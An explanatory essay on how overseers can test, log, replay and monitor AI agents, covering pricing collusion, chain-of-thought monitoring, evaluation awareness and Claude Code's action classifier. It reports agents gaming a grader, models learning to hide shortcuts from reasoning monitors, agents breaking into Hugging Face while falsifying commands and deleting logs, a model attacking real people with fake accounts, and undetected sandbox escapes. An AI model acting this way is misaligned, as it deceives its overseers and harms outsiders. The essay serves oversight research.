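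Under one proposal, examiners would keep the tests secret and replace them often, so that developers could not train agents to pass them. They would measure prices and profits, and run each agent against copies of itself and against programs known to collude or compete. Each certificate would cover only the instructions the examiners had tested, and modifying the model would void it. A shop that edited its agent's instructions every week would need 52 certificates a year, unless examiners found a safe way to certify agents more broadly.

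Riemer and colleagues leave the full design, including the pass mark, to later work, so nobody knows how many competitive agents would fail. GPT-5.4 scored a profit gain of 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.16, over 20 runs in which it was told only to maximise profit. If the pass mark were 0.1, those runs would be too few to tell whether it should pass.

Their case for certification also has little to do with irreversible harm. A firm that overcharges drivers by 20 cents a gallon could pay them back if someone proved the collusion. They argue for acting in advance because nobody is likely to prove it, which is one of Shavell's conditions for doing so.

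Behavioural tests are less useful for the rare disasters that most need prevention, even if the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Liu shows in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* that a safe agent and an unsafe one can behave identically in every test if the dangerous situation never comes up. If it comes up only rarely, examiners need a very large number of tests. They can detect collusion from average prices over a few hundred rounds, but if an agent destroys records in one task out of 100,000, they would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Liu accepts that other evidence can fill the gap, including restrictions on what the agent is able to do. For example, examiners don't need to test whether an agent would delete backups if it has no permission to delete them.

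## Whether logs show why an agent acted

Courts tolerate matching prices largely because they can't tell why a firm chose its price. With an AI agent, a log might show why it acted. Suppose the retailer's agent pays a forged $900 invoice, and its stated reasoning is that the supplier emailed last week about a new bank account. An investigator would want to know what the agent did, what caused it to pay, and whether the stated reasoning is true.

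The bank's records show that the agent sent $900 to a certain account, and the log shows that the agent received the email. But the agent may pay every invoice under $1,000 regardless of what is in the emails. In that case the email didn't cause the payment, even though every fact in the reasoning is correct. If the retailer believed the explanation, it would tighten its checks on new bank accounts, and the agent would keep paying other forged invoices.

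### What the outcome leaves out

Without a log, an overseer may not even know what the agent did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators should track and analyse each agent's inputs, execution and outputs, as well as whether it passed or failed a test. They point out that an agent can pass by taking a shortcut, do something dangerous on the way to a correct answer, or fail because of a fault in the test.

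One study analyzed agents' logs from τ-Bench Airline, which tests how well agents handle an airline's customers. It found that the benchmark's standard scores had understated by nearly 50% how reliably agents could complete the same task five times out of five. The logs also revealed failures that would matter in real use but did not show up in the scores. An overseer with only the scores would have underrated these agents and missed some of their faults, so logs can reduce both false positives and false negatives.

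In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes an experiment in which the outcome was even more misleading. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems and told them not to cheat. The agents had properly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, agents had used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved. Nine agents exploited it, and five more did so after hesitating. Another 24 refused to cheat and objected, while 62 never knew about the flaw. An overseer who saw only the results might have accepted all 71 solutions. One who learned of the cheating but had no log might have shut down all 100 agents, which would have been a false positive for the 86 that had not cheated.

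### Accurate reasoning and collusive prices

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) examines whether an agent's reasoning reveals tacit collusion. Nine language models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two firms, and eight of them also did so in markets with three. In each round, an agent saw its own and its rivals' last prices and its total profit so far. It then had to reason step by step and choose a price. One set of instructions asked it to maximise long-run profit, and another added that a lower price might attract customers. Neither mentioned collusion.

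Lee and Park then compared the causes agents stated with those the price data suggested. For the two-firm markets, a separate language model read the agents' reasoning and listed every causal claim, such as that a rival's price cut would reduce the agent's sales. A claim counted if it appeared in at least five of the 300 rounds. Lee and Park checked 40 pieces of reasoning by hand and found that 87% of the listed claims were correct and that the model had listed 93% of the claims it should have.

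Lee and Park looked for the actual causes using statistical tests of whether one quantity helps to predict another. A rival's price counts as an influence if its past values improve a forecast of the agent's next price beyond what the agent's own past prices can do. They scored how well the stated influences matched the actual ones, with 1 for a perfect match, across four quantities: the agent's price, the rival's price, the agent's sales and its profit. For the three-firm markets, they used a simpler check of whether the rivals an agent mentioned were the ones whose prices were linked to its own.

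They also compared the intent expressed in each agent's reasoning with the intent suggested by its prices. They sorted each round's reasoning into competitive, cooperative or neutral according to its wording, and sorted each price into the same categories by whether it was below, above or close to the rival's last price. The intent gap ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that an agent's reasoning fell into each category as often as its prices did.

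| Model | Profit gain, two firms | Profit gain, three firms | Match between stated and actual causes, two firms | Intent gap, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

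As before, a profit gain of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. The three models missing from the table all earned less than competitive profits.

GPT-5 described the causes of its prices more accurately than any other model, but still earned more than half of the extra profit available to a monopoly. Sonnet and Llama had similarly low accuracy scores, but Sonnet earned almost the full monopoly profit while Llama priced below cost. Lee and Park could therefore infer little about whether an agent was colluding from the accuracy of its reasoning. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and some results varied widely. In the three-firm markets, Sonnet's average profit gain under the first set of instructions was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69 over three runs.

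Sonnet's reasoning may have been true despite its low accuracy score. In one three-firm run, its agents all wrote about one another's prices, but the statistical test found only one of the six possible influences. Sonnet's prices could settle near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stay there, and the test can't detect an influence between prices that hardly move. Each agent might have responded sharply if another had cut its price.

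Harrington's definition of collusion limits what any log can prove, because it depends on what a firm would do if its rival cut its price. When collusion works, the rival doesn't cut its price, so even a complete log of the market would not contain the firm's response. Logs from real markets are also less complete than Lee and Park's, which recorded everything the agents knew while costs stayed fixed. If two petrol stations raised their prices after a refinery fire that was missing from both agents' logs, the test might wrongly indicate that one station was following the other.

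### Why a search for admissions would miss it

An overseer who looked for agents that gave false accounts of their pricing would suspect GPT-5 least. Looking for admissions might not work either. A pricing agent might write, "If I cut to $1.60, my rival will follow and we will both earn less." This is an accurate forecast and a good reason to keep the price high, and it contains no promise, agreement or hint that the agent considers the price improper. The two petrol station owners keep their prices at $3.30 through exactly the same reasoning.

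The overseer could flag every agent that considers how its rivals will react, but this would also catch many competitive agents, as would a ban on every program that uses rivals' prices.

Lee and Park are more hopeful about the two Claude models, whose stated intentions closely matched their prices. They think a regulator could recognise the coordination from the reasoning alone, although the accuracy of that reasoning wouldn't prompt anyone to look. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in their paper's subtitle that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. Lee and Park measured how well reasoning matched behaviour, but they didn't test how many collusive agents a monitor would miss when reading it. Riemer and colleagues ran a similar test, and the reasoning misled most of their raters.

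The intent gap is also a rough measure. It compares an agent's price with its rival's last price, so two agents that both charge the monopoly price count as neutral.

Lee and Park recommend that regulators start with prices and profits, and treat the reasoning as supporting evidence. They acknowledge that market data may reveal excessive prices without showing which agent is responsible. The reasoning could help there, provided the overseer has decided in advance what counts as harm. For example, the refund agent might write that a customer is unlikely to appeal over $12 and offer her a voucher instead of the refund she is owed. A monitor looking for admissions of wrongdoing would miss this, but one instructed to look for refusals based on a customer's reluctance to appeal would catch it.

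### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

A developer may be tempted to train a model not to write admissions in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning a good score without properly doing the task, also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

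According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start of training and 1,260 in a similar batch at the end. An overseer who relied on the model's reasoning would have found 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end, and might have concluded that the model was improving. But the overseer would have missed 112 at the start and about 459 at the end.

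During training, the absence of any mention of a shortcut also became weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. If honest solutions never mention shortcuts, this absence reduced the odds of a shortcut by a factor of about nine at the start of training, but by a factor of less than three at the end.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that applied the penalty, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, had already reported the same pattern. Light pressure on the reasoning made agents behave better, but strong pressure led them to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

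The OpenAI paper also shows that developers stand to lose an effective way to detect cheating. GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating at programming tasks by reading that model's reasoning, and this could work far better than looking only at its actions and outputs.

Courts lose evidence in a similar way when they ban a business practice, as Easterbrook observed, but a lawyer can still question an accused firm's employees or find an old email. A model that has learned to omit something from its reasoning may leave no other trace of why it acted.

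The retailer can safely block a payment because of something in the agent's reasoning, since blocking doesn't change the model. But if the model's developer then trains it to produce fewer flags, the model may learn to leave evidence of bad payments out of its reasoning. Penalising only the bad payments, and not the reasoning, doesn't fully solve this. If the developer finds bad payments by reading the reasoning, it will penalise only those the agent mentions, so training will still reward the agent for not mentioning them. The developer also needs to find bad payments in other ways, such as through complaints from customers and banks. Deployers have a similar incentive, because a retailer that fears a fine for what its logs contain will keep fewer of them unless the law requires it to keep them.

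A model's stated reasoning can be unreliable even if nobody penalises the model for being candid. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a common technique, which discourages them from drifting far from their original behaviour, learned to cheat while their reasoning described really solving the problem. Lee and Park also cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which models that used a planted hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. For such reasons, some developers build monitors that ignore an agent's reasoning.

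### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

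These records showed in some detail what the agents did. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators could also trace how the agents divided the work. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

The agents' recorded reasoning also suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's grader worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the grader would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's early account, relayed by the technology news site The Decoder, was that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, which is what their actions suggest.

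The agents were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. A list of their actions could not have revealed the false belief behind the attack, but knowing about it matters for preventing another. Removing the impossible tasks might have done a lot, while guarding the solutions more closely would have done little. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so clearer instructions might not have stopped them.

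The investigators had some reason to trust the agents' reasoning. Many agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions to fool the grader, but they did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one possible explanation it gives is that OpenAI tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to disguise it. If so, the investigation could establish a motive partly because OpenAI had avoided the mistake that Google made.

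The record of actions was less trustworthy. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), agents made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes these as easily noticed tests. But METR couldn't rule out more elaborate deceptions, and its automated search missed some cases that the investigators knew about. Agents also altered or deleted logs they could reach, although the investigators relied on a separate record that the agents apparently never managed to edit.

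Other gaps had more ordinary causes. The transcripts were missing a small part of the agents' activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct many of the times. They never found out why a large group of agents all stopped early on 12 July.

The investigators had the records but couldn't read them all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. The agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One agent's summary failed to make clear that the conduct it described was malicious and deceptive. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which is cheap for explaining a major security breach but far too much for a disputed refund.

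The investigators also had no access to the model responsible for most of the attack, so they couldn't test whether it would have behaved differently if its tasks had been solvable. OpenAI had set the period they could study, and questions about how training produced the behaviour were out of scope. The logs were therefore good evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve, but not of why they were willing to break into another company to achieve it.

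### What a log must contain

Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to study inputs, execution and outputs. These are a good starting point, but the Hugging Face case shows that an investigator needs more. The table lists what the retailer should record to be able to use its log as evidence.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, messages and tool results | What information the agent had | The email about the supplier's new bank account |
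| Actions, confirmed by the system that carried them out | What the agent did | The bank's own record of the payment |
| Stated reasoning, unedited | What the agent may have been trying to do | Its explanation for trusting the email |
| Messages and files shared between agents | Whether several agents acted together | A note from the purchasing agent asking for quick payment |
| Model version, settings and permissions | Which agent to test afterwards | The model in use that day and its refund limit |
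| Times from a single clock, with any gaps marked | What happened first | Whether the email arrived before the payment |

The agent shouldn't be able to change any of these records. The retailer may be unable to keep false results out of the agent's own transcript, since the agent can interfere with any tool that produces its results. But the retailer can check the transcript against a record from a system the agent doesn't control. If the transcript shows a $40 refund and the bank's statement shows $400, the retailer knows something is wrong even if the reasoning looks innocent.

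A separate log for each agent is also not enough. In the Hugging Face attack, a single transcript would have shown one agent reading and writing messages, but not that hundreds of others were working on the same project. A pricing agent's log should include rivals' prices and changes in costs, because these may explain a price increase that would otherwise look like collusion.

The retailer should keep records of ordinary payments as well as suspicious ones, so that it can compare the two. Suppose the log contains 200 invoices with new bank details, and 100 of them came with an email announcing the change. If the agent paid 97 of the invoices with an email and 96 of those without, the emails probably had little effect, even if the agent mentioned them in its reasoning. If it paid 97 and 40, the emails seem important. But suppliers that announce a change may also send neater invoices, and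 the agent might be responding to the neatness. To find out, the retailer would have to give the agent the same invoice again without the email.

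## Whether replay and probing show what an agent would do

Replaying the run without the supplier's email can show whether the email led the retailer's agent to pay the forged invoice, but only if the retailer also knows how often the agent would pay with the email included.

### How a rerun isolates a cause

The retailer first restores everything in the agent's context at that moment: its instructions, the messages it had read and the results its tools had returned. It then removes the email and lets the same model continue on its own, say 20 times. Finally, it runs the agent another 20 times with the email left in.

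Suppose the agent pays the invoice in six of the 20 reruns without the email. Whether the email mattered depends on how often the agent pays with it, which the single original payment cannot establish. If the agent pays in 19 of 20 unchanged reruns, the email made a large difference. If it pays in seven, the email made almost no difference, and the original payment was largely due to chance.

The retailer can test a remedy with the same procedure by replacing one of the agent's actions instead of removing an email. For example, it could make the agent look up the supplier's old bank details and see whether the agent still pays. A remedy that works doesn't necessarily show where the mistake began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, the retailer could repair the run at either step.

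### Repairing failures afterwards

Canale and Soulis (2026) used this procedure in *ReplayRCA* to measure how well language models can diagnose an agent's mistakes. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy filed beside the current one. A program compared the final state of the office with the correct one, to the cent, so nobody had to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

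Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures that the agents repeated reliably. They showed each one to 13 language models and told them that the agent had failed, but not why. Each model had to name one step and one replacement action. The program restored the office to that step, carried out the replacement and ran the original agent from there five separate times. The score was the share of these runs that succeeded, minus the success rate of five unchanged reruns from the same step.

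The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the weakest raised it by 32.3. The margins of error were about ten points, and no two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not resolved by any model.

When the program picked a step at random and changed nothing, the agents still succeeded in 27.7% of reruns. Without this comparison, a worthless diagnosis could have earned credit for those successes. In one case, an agent had not sent a customer a complete email. Nine models corrected the email, and with each correction the agent succeeded in at least four of five reruns, compared with one of five unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five reruns, although it succeeded in three of five unchanged.

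Five reruns can be enough to estimate an average over 62 failures, but they are too few to judge one disputed payment. If four of five changed runs succeed and one of five unchanged runs does, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The diagnoses also varied. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same failures again, it chose a different step in 26% of them.

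Earlier tests scored a diagnosis by whether it agreed with a human's or model's opinion of where the agent went wrong. On some of those tests, always naming the last step is marked correct at least two thirds of the time. In ReplayRCA, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models' most common choice more often than any rival did, but ranked only eighth at repairing failures. An overseer should therefore test an explanation before relying on it, even if several experts find it convincing.

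### Preventing failures as they happen

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. A supervisor watched a recorded run and saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the agent carried it out. It could replace one action per run. The 87 runs were the same 62 failures plus 25 successes, and the supervisor wasn't told which were which. Replacing an action in a successful run counts here as a false positive.

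| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Gain in success on failing runs | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The false positives did almost no damage, because the agents usually went on to finish the task. But 25 runs are too few to estimate their rate precisely. Gemini's two false positives are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 26%. The runs also contained far more failures than a retailer would normally see. If one task in 100 were heading for failure, a supervisor with Gemini's rates would correctly interrupt about 10 of every 1,000 tasks and wrongly interrupt about 79, so about 11% of its interruptions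 would be correct.

Interrupting a failing run often didn't save it. GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted all 62 failing runs, but this raised their success rate by only 30.6 percentage points. When it diagnosed the same failures afterwards, its corrections raised the rate by 45.2 points. Its timing may explain the gap, since in 40% of the failures it intervened before the step it later blamed. Four fifths of its interventions also only made the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake. The three other models that took both roles showed no clear gap. A retailer choosing a monitor should still test it on live decisions, because how well it explains past failures may not predict how well it prevents new ones.

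### Failures that don't repeat

These results describe only failures that recur. The agents failed 124 tasks outright, and Canale and Soulis kept the 78 that an agent failed in at least two of three attempts. They added 65 successes and reran all 143 unchanged. They then dropped 40 runs as too unstable: 16 failures where the agent succeeded more than 20% of the time, and 24 successes where it succeeded less than 80% of the time. That left 62 failures, half of the original 124.

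This was a sensible way to build a test, because a diagnosis can't improve much on an agent that usually succeeds on its second attempt. A retailer can't select its failures this way, though, and it may most want to explain a payment that the agent would make only once in 50 tries. Replay can estimate that rate, but there may be no single step to correct.

Better agents may leave more failures of this kind. Canale and Soulis gave a stronger agent, built on Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 attempts, and only three failures repeated. None of the three was usable, because the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of unchanged reruns. The agents in all these runs were making honest mistakes, and an agent trying to hide something could be harder to diagnose.

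### Auditing prices without rerunning anything

Sethi's simulation test reruns a seller's pricing algorithm, but a competition authority may not have a copy. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) develops an audit that uses records of the seller's prices and sales instead. It improves on a method that Hartline and other colleagues proposed in 2024. Every seller that uses a pricing algorithm would have to pass the audit.

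The audit measures "calibrated regret". For each price the seller charged, the auditor works out how much more it could have earned by charging a different price on those occasions. A seller with low regret was responding to the market about as profitably as it could, as a competitor would. A colluding seller has high regret because it passes up the profit from undercutting its rivals.

Suppose a shop sells phone chargers that cost it $6 each. Its algorithm charges $10 on busy days and $8 on quiet days, and half of the days are busy.

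| Price | Busy day: sales | Busy day: profit | Quiet day: sales | Quiet day: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 120 | $240 | 60 | $120 (price charged) |
| $9 | 100 | $300 | 20 | $60 |
| $10 | 65 | $260 (price charged) | 10 | $40 |

On busy days, the shop would have earned $40 more by charging $9. On quiet days, it couldn't have done better than $8. Its calibrated regret is therefore $20 a day on average.

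A weaker measure compares the shop's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. No single price would have averaged more than $180 a day, and the shop made $190, so it would pass a test based on this measure. The 2024 paper showed that a seller with inside knowledge of demand could use this weakness to collude. Hartline and colleagues now show that neither seller needs such knowledge. One seller can manipulate a common type of learning algorithm into keeping prices high, and both sellers will pass the weaker test.

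The auditor also has to estimate what the shop would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The 2024 audit solved this by requiring the algorithm to choose prices partly at random, with some chance of choosing each possible price. A competitive shop that never charged $10.00, because $9.99 looks cheaper, could not pass without changing its algorithm. The 2025 version removes this source of false positives. For prices the shop never tried, the auditor assumes the highest regret the data allow, and passes the shop if its total regret is still low. A shop that hasn't colluded can still fail if it sets prices incompetently.

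False negatives arise mainly because the auditor is uncertain about the shop's costs. The auditor may know only that a charger costs the shop between $5 and $8, and passes the shop if its regret would be low at any cost in that range. If the charger cost $7.25, the shop's prices would have been the most profitable on both kinds of day, so the shop passes with no regret. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, learning algorithms that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the range extended far above the true cost. An authority would therefore need to investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, which brings back some of the case-by-case inquiry that the audit was meant to avoid.

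The audit evaluates one run of an algorithm by its results. It can't show how the algorithm would price in another market, so an overseer who wants to know that still has to test the algorithm.

### When an agent recognises a test

Probing is informative only if an agent behaves in constructed situations as it would in real ones, but many recent models consider that they may be in a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release. Their *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, according to a Chinese news report on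 the institute's findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

Recognition on this scale could make a clean result almost useless as evidence. Suppose a faulty agent would pay 5% of forged invoices in normal use, and the retailer tests it on 100 forgeries. If the agent can't tell that they are tests, it has a 0.6% chance of refusing them all, so a clean result is about 170 times as likely from an agent that never pays forgeries as from the faulty one. But if the faulty agent recognises 96 of the tests and refuses those, it has an 81% chance of refusing the other four too, and a clean result is only 1.2 times as likely from the sound agent.

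That is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of a test seemed to shape some choice in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic said little about whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

Other researchers have measured the effect by changing how aware a model is of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. Adding a line at the top that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result tentative.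 Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, likewise reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's line, which also stated what the benchmark measured, had such a strong effect. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly might fail a test even though it would behave acceptably in real use, so recognizing a test can cause false positives as well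 as false negatives.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside a cybersecurity exercise (AISI, 2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The exercise deliberately included internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

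In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Asking an agent what it would do therefore can't replace a behavioural test. Good conduct loses much of its value as evidence if the model thought the situation was simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even then.

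Newer models behaved better after this incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved the models or because the models had realised they were in a test.

The December findings also weaken the case for the alternatives to probing. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes. An agent that can reason this much without writing it down can leave a lot out of its log. Another experiment, 凤凰网科技 reports, tested whether models could break out of a restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded unnoticed, compared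 with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

### Making tests resemble ordinary work

One reply to this objection is to build tests from real records. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes how OpenAI samples people's conversations with its released models and has an unreleased model answer them. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments for agents. The retailer could take last month's invoices from its log and change one bank account number. The spelling mistakes, delays and half-finished conversations would all be real, so the agent would have little besides the account number to make it suspicious.

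Realism is harder to maintain in long tasks. If the agent responds to the altered invoice by writing to the supplier, the log contains no reply, so the retailer has to invent one. The agent might notice that the invented replies always arrive within a second.

The retailer can avoid this by planting a few forged invoices in the agent's live work and blocking the payments at the bank. The agent can then recognise the test only by spotting the forgery, which is what the retailer wants it to do. This works for invoices, but nobody could safely give the agent a real chance to delete the customer records.

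Overseers can also measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on recognising a test. The retailer could run the same 500 forged invoices with and without a line that describes them as a test. If the agent pays 2% of them either way, recognition probably doesn't explain its good behaviour. If it pays 2% with the line and 10% without it, the 10% figure is the better estimate of how it would treat real forgeries, though it may still be too low if the agent recognised some tests without being told. Activation monitors, which read a model's internal states, might detect that it suspects a test even when it doesn't write this down.

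### What replay can establish in a real deployment

In the simulated office, the same action always had the same result, and the program checked that every restored step matched the original exactly. A retailer can restore what its agent had read but not the rest of the world.

| Claim about an agent | What the overseer needs | How well replay supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The email led it to pay the invoice | The same model version and everything it had read | Well, because its next action answers the question |
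| Checking with the supplier would have prevented the loss | A realistic reply from the supplier | Only as well as the overseer can imitate the supplier |
| It would punish a rival's price cut | The same model version and altered price data | Well for its first response, poorly for where prices would settle |
| It will refuse forged invoices next year | Many varied forgeries and an unchanged model | Poorly, once the model or the forgeries change |

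Replay is most reliable until the agent takes an action that differs from the original run. Up to that point, the retailer can feed the agent the recorded responses from banks, suppliers and websites, but after that it has to simulate them. The retailer must also disconnect the agent from the real systems, or each rerun might send another $900.

Other agents cause a similar problem. If an overseer reruns one petrol station's pricing agent with a lower price at the station across the road, the agent's first response is good evidence of what it would do. But the rival's agent would then respond too, and small errors in simulating that agent could grow with each round. The first few responses may still be enough to test for collusion as Harrington defines it, because the overseer can introduce a price cut in the replay, and market logs usually lack one.

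A replay of the wrong model proves much less. Suppliers update the models they serve over the internet, sometimes without changing the name, and eventually withdraw them. Canale and Soulis point out that an overseer can keep a fixed copy only if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the retailer's supplier replaces the model in March, an April replay of a February payment tests a different agent. If the new model refuses to pay, that doesn't show why the old one paid. A retailer that uses a supplier's model should therefore replay serious incidents within days, as far as its replay budget allows, and store the results with the log.

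## What the two errors cost in deployed agents

How strict an overseer should be depends partly on how often it makes each error in real use. Anthropic has published both rates for Claude Code, an agent that writes software by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each command or edit. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and could also switch them off. Some check was clearly necessary, because Claude had misread an instruction at Anthropic and deleted parallel versions of a program from a shared server. It had also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database.

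### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as text search. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those with version-control software. The classifier checks the rest, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

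The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter passes an action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This second stage can release acceptable actions that the filter flagged, but it can't catch unacceptable ones that the filter passed.

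At both stages, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already agreed. It also removed the results of the agent's tools, because a file or web page may contain a prompt injection, text planted to hijack an agent. When Anthropic put the explanations and results back, the classifier did worse on real unwanted actions. When it removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer harmful actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

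The classifier therefore does not use the kind of evidence that explained the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic regards the classifier as a complement to monitors that read an agent's reasoning. The classifier can block a harmful command even if the agent has hidden its intentions, and a monitor of the reasoning can catch a harmful plan even if each command looks innocent.

### What the second reading changes

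In March 2026, Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and false negatives on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The table applies the resulting rates to a million actions, assuming one in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
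| Acceptable actions blocked | 84,915 | 3,996 |
| Harmful actions that pass | 66 | 170 |
| Precision | 1% | 17% |

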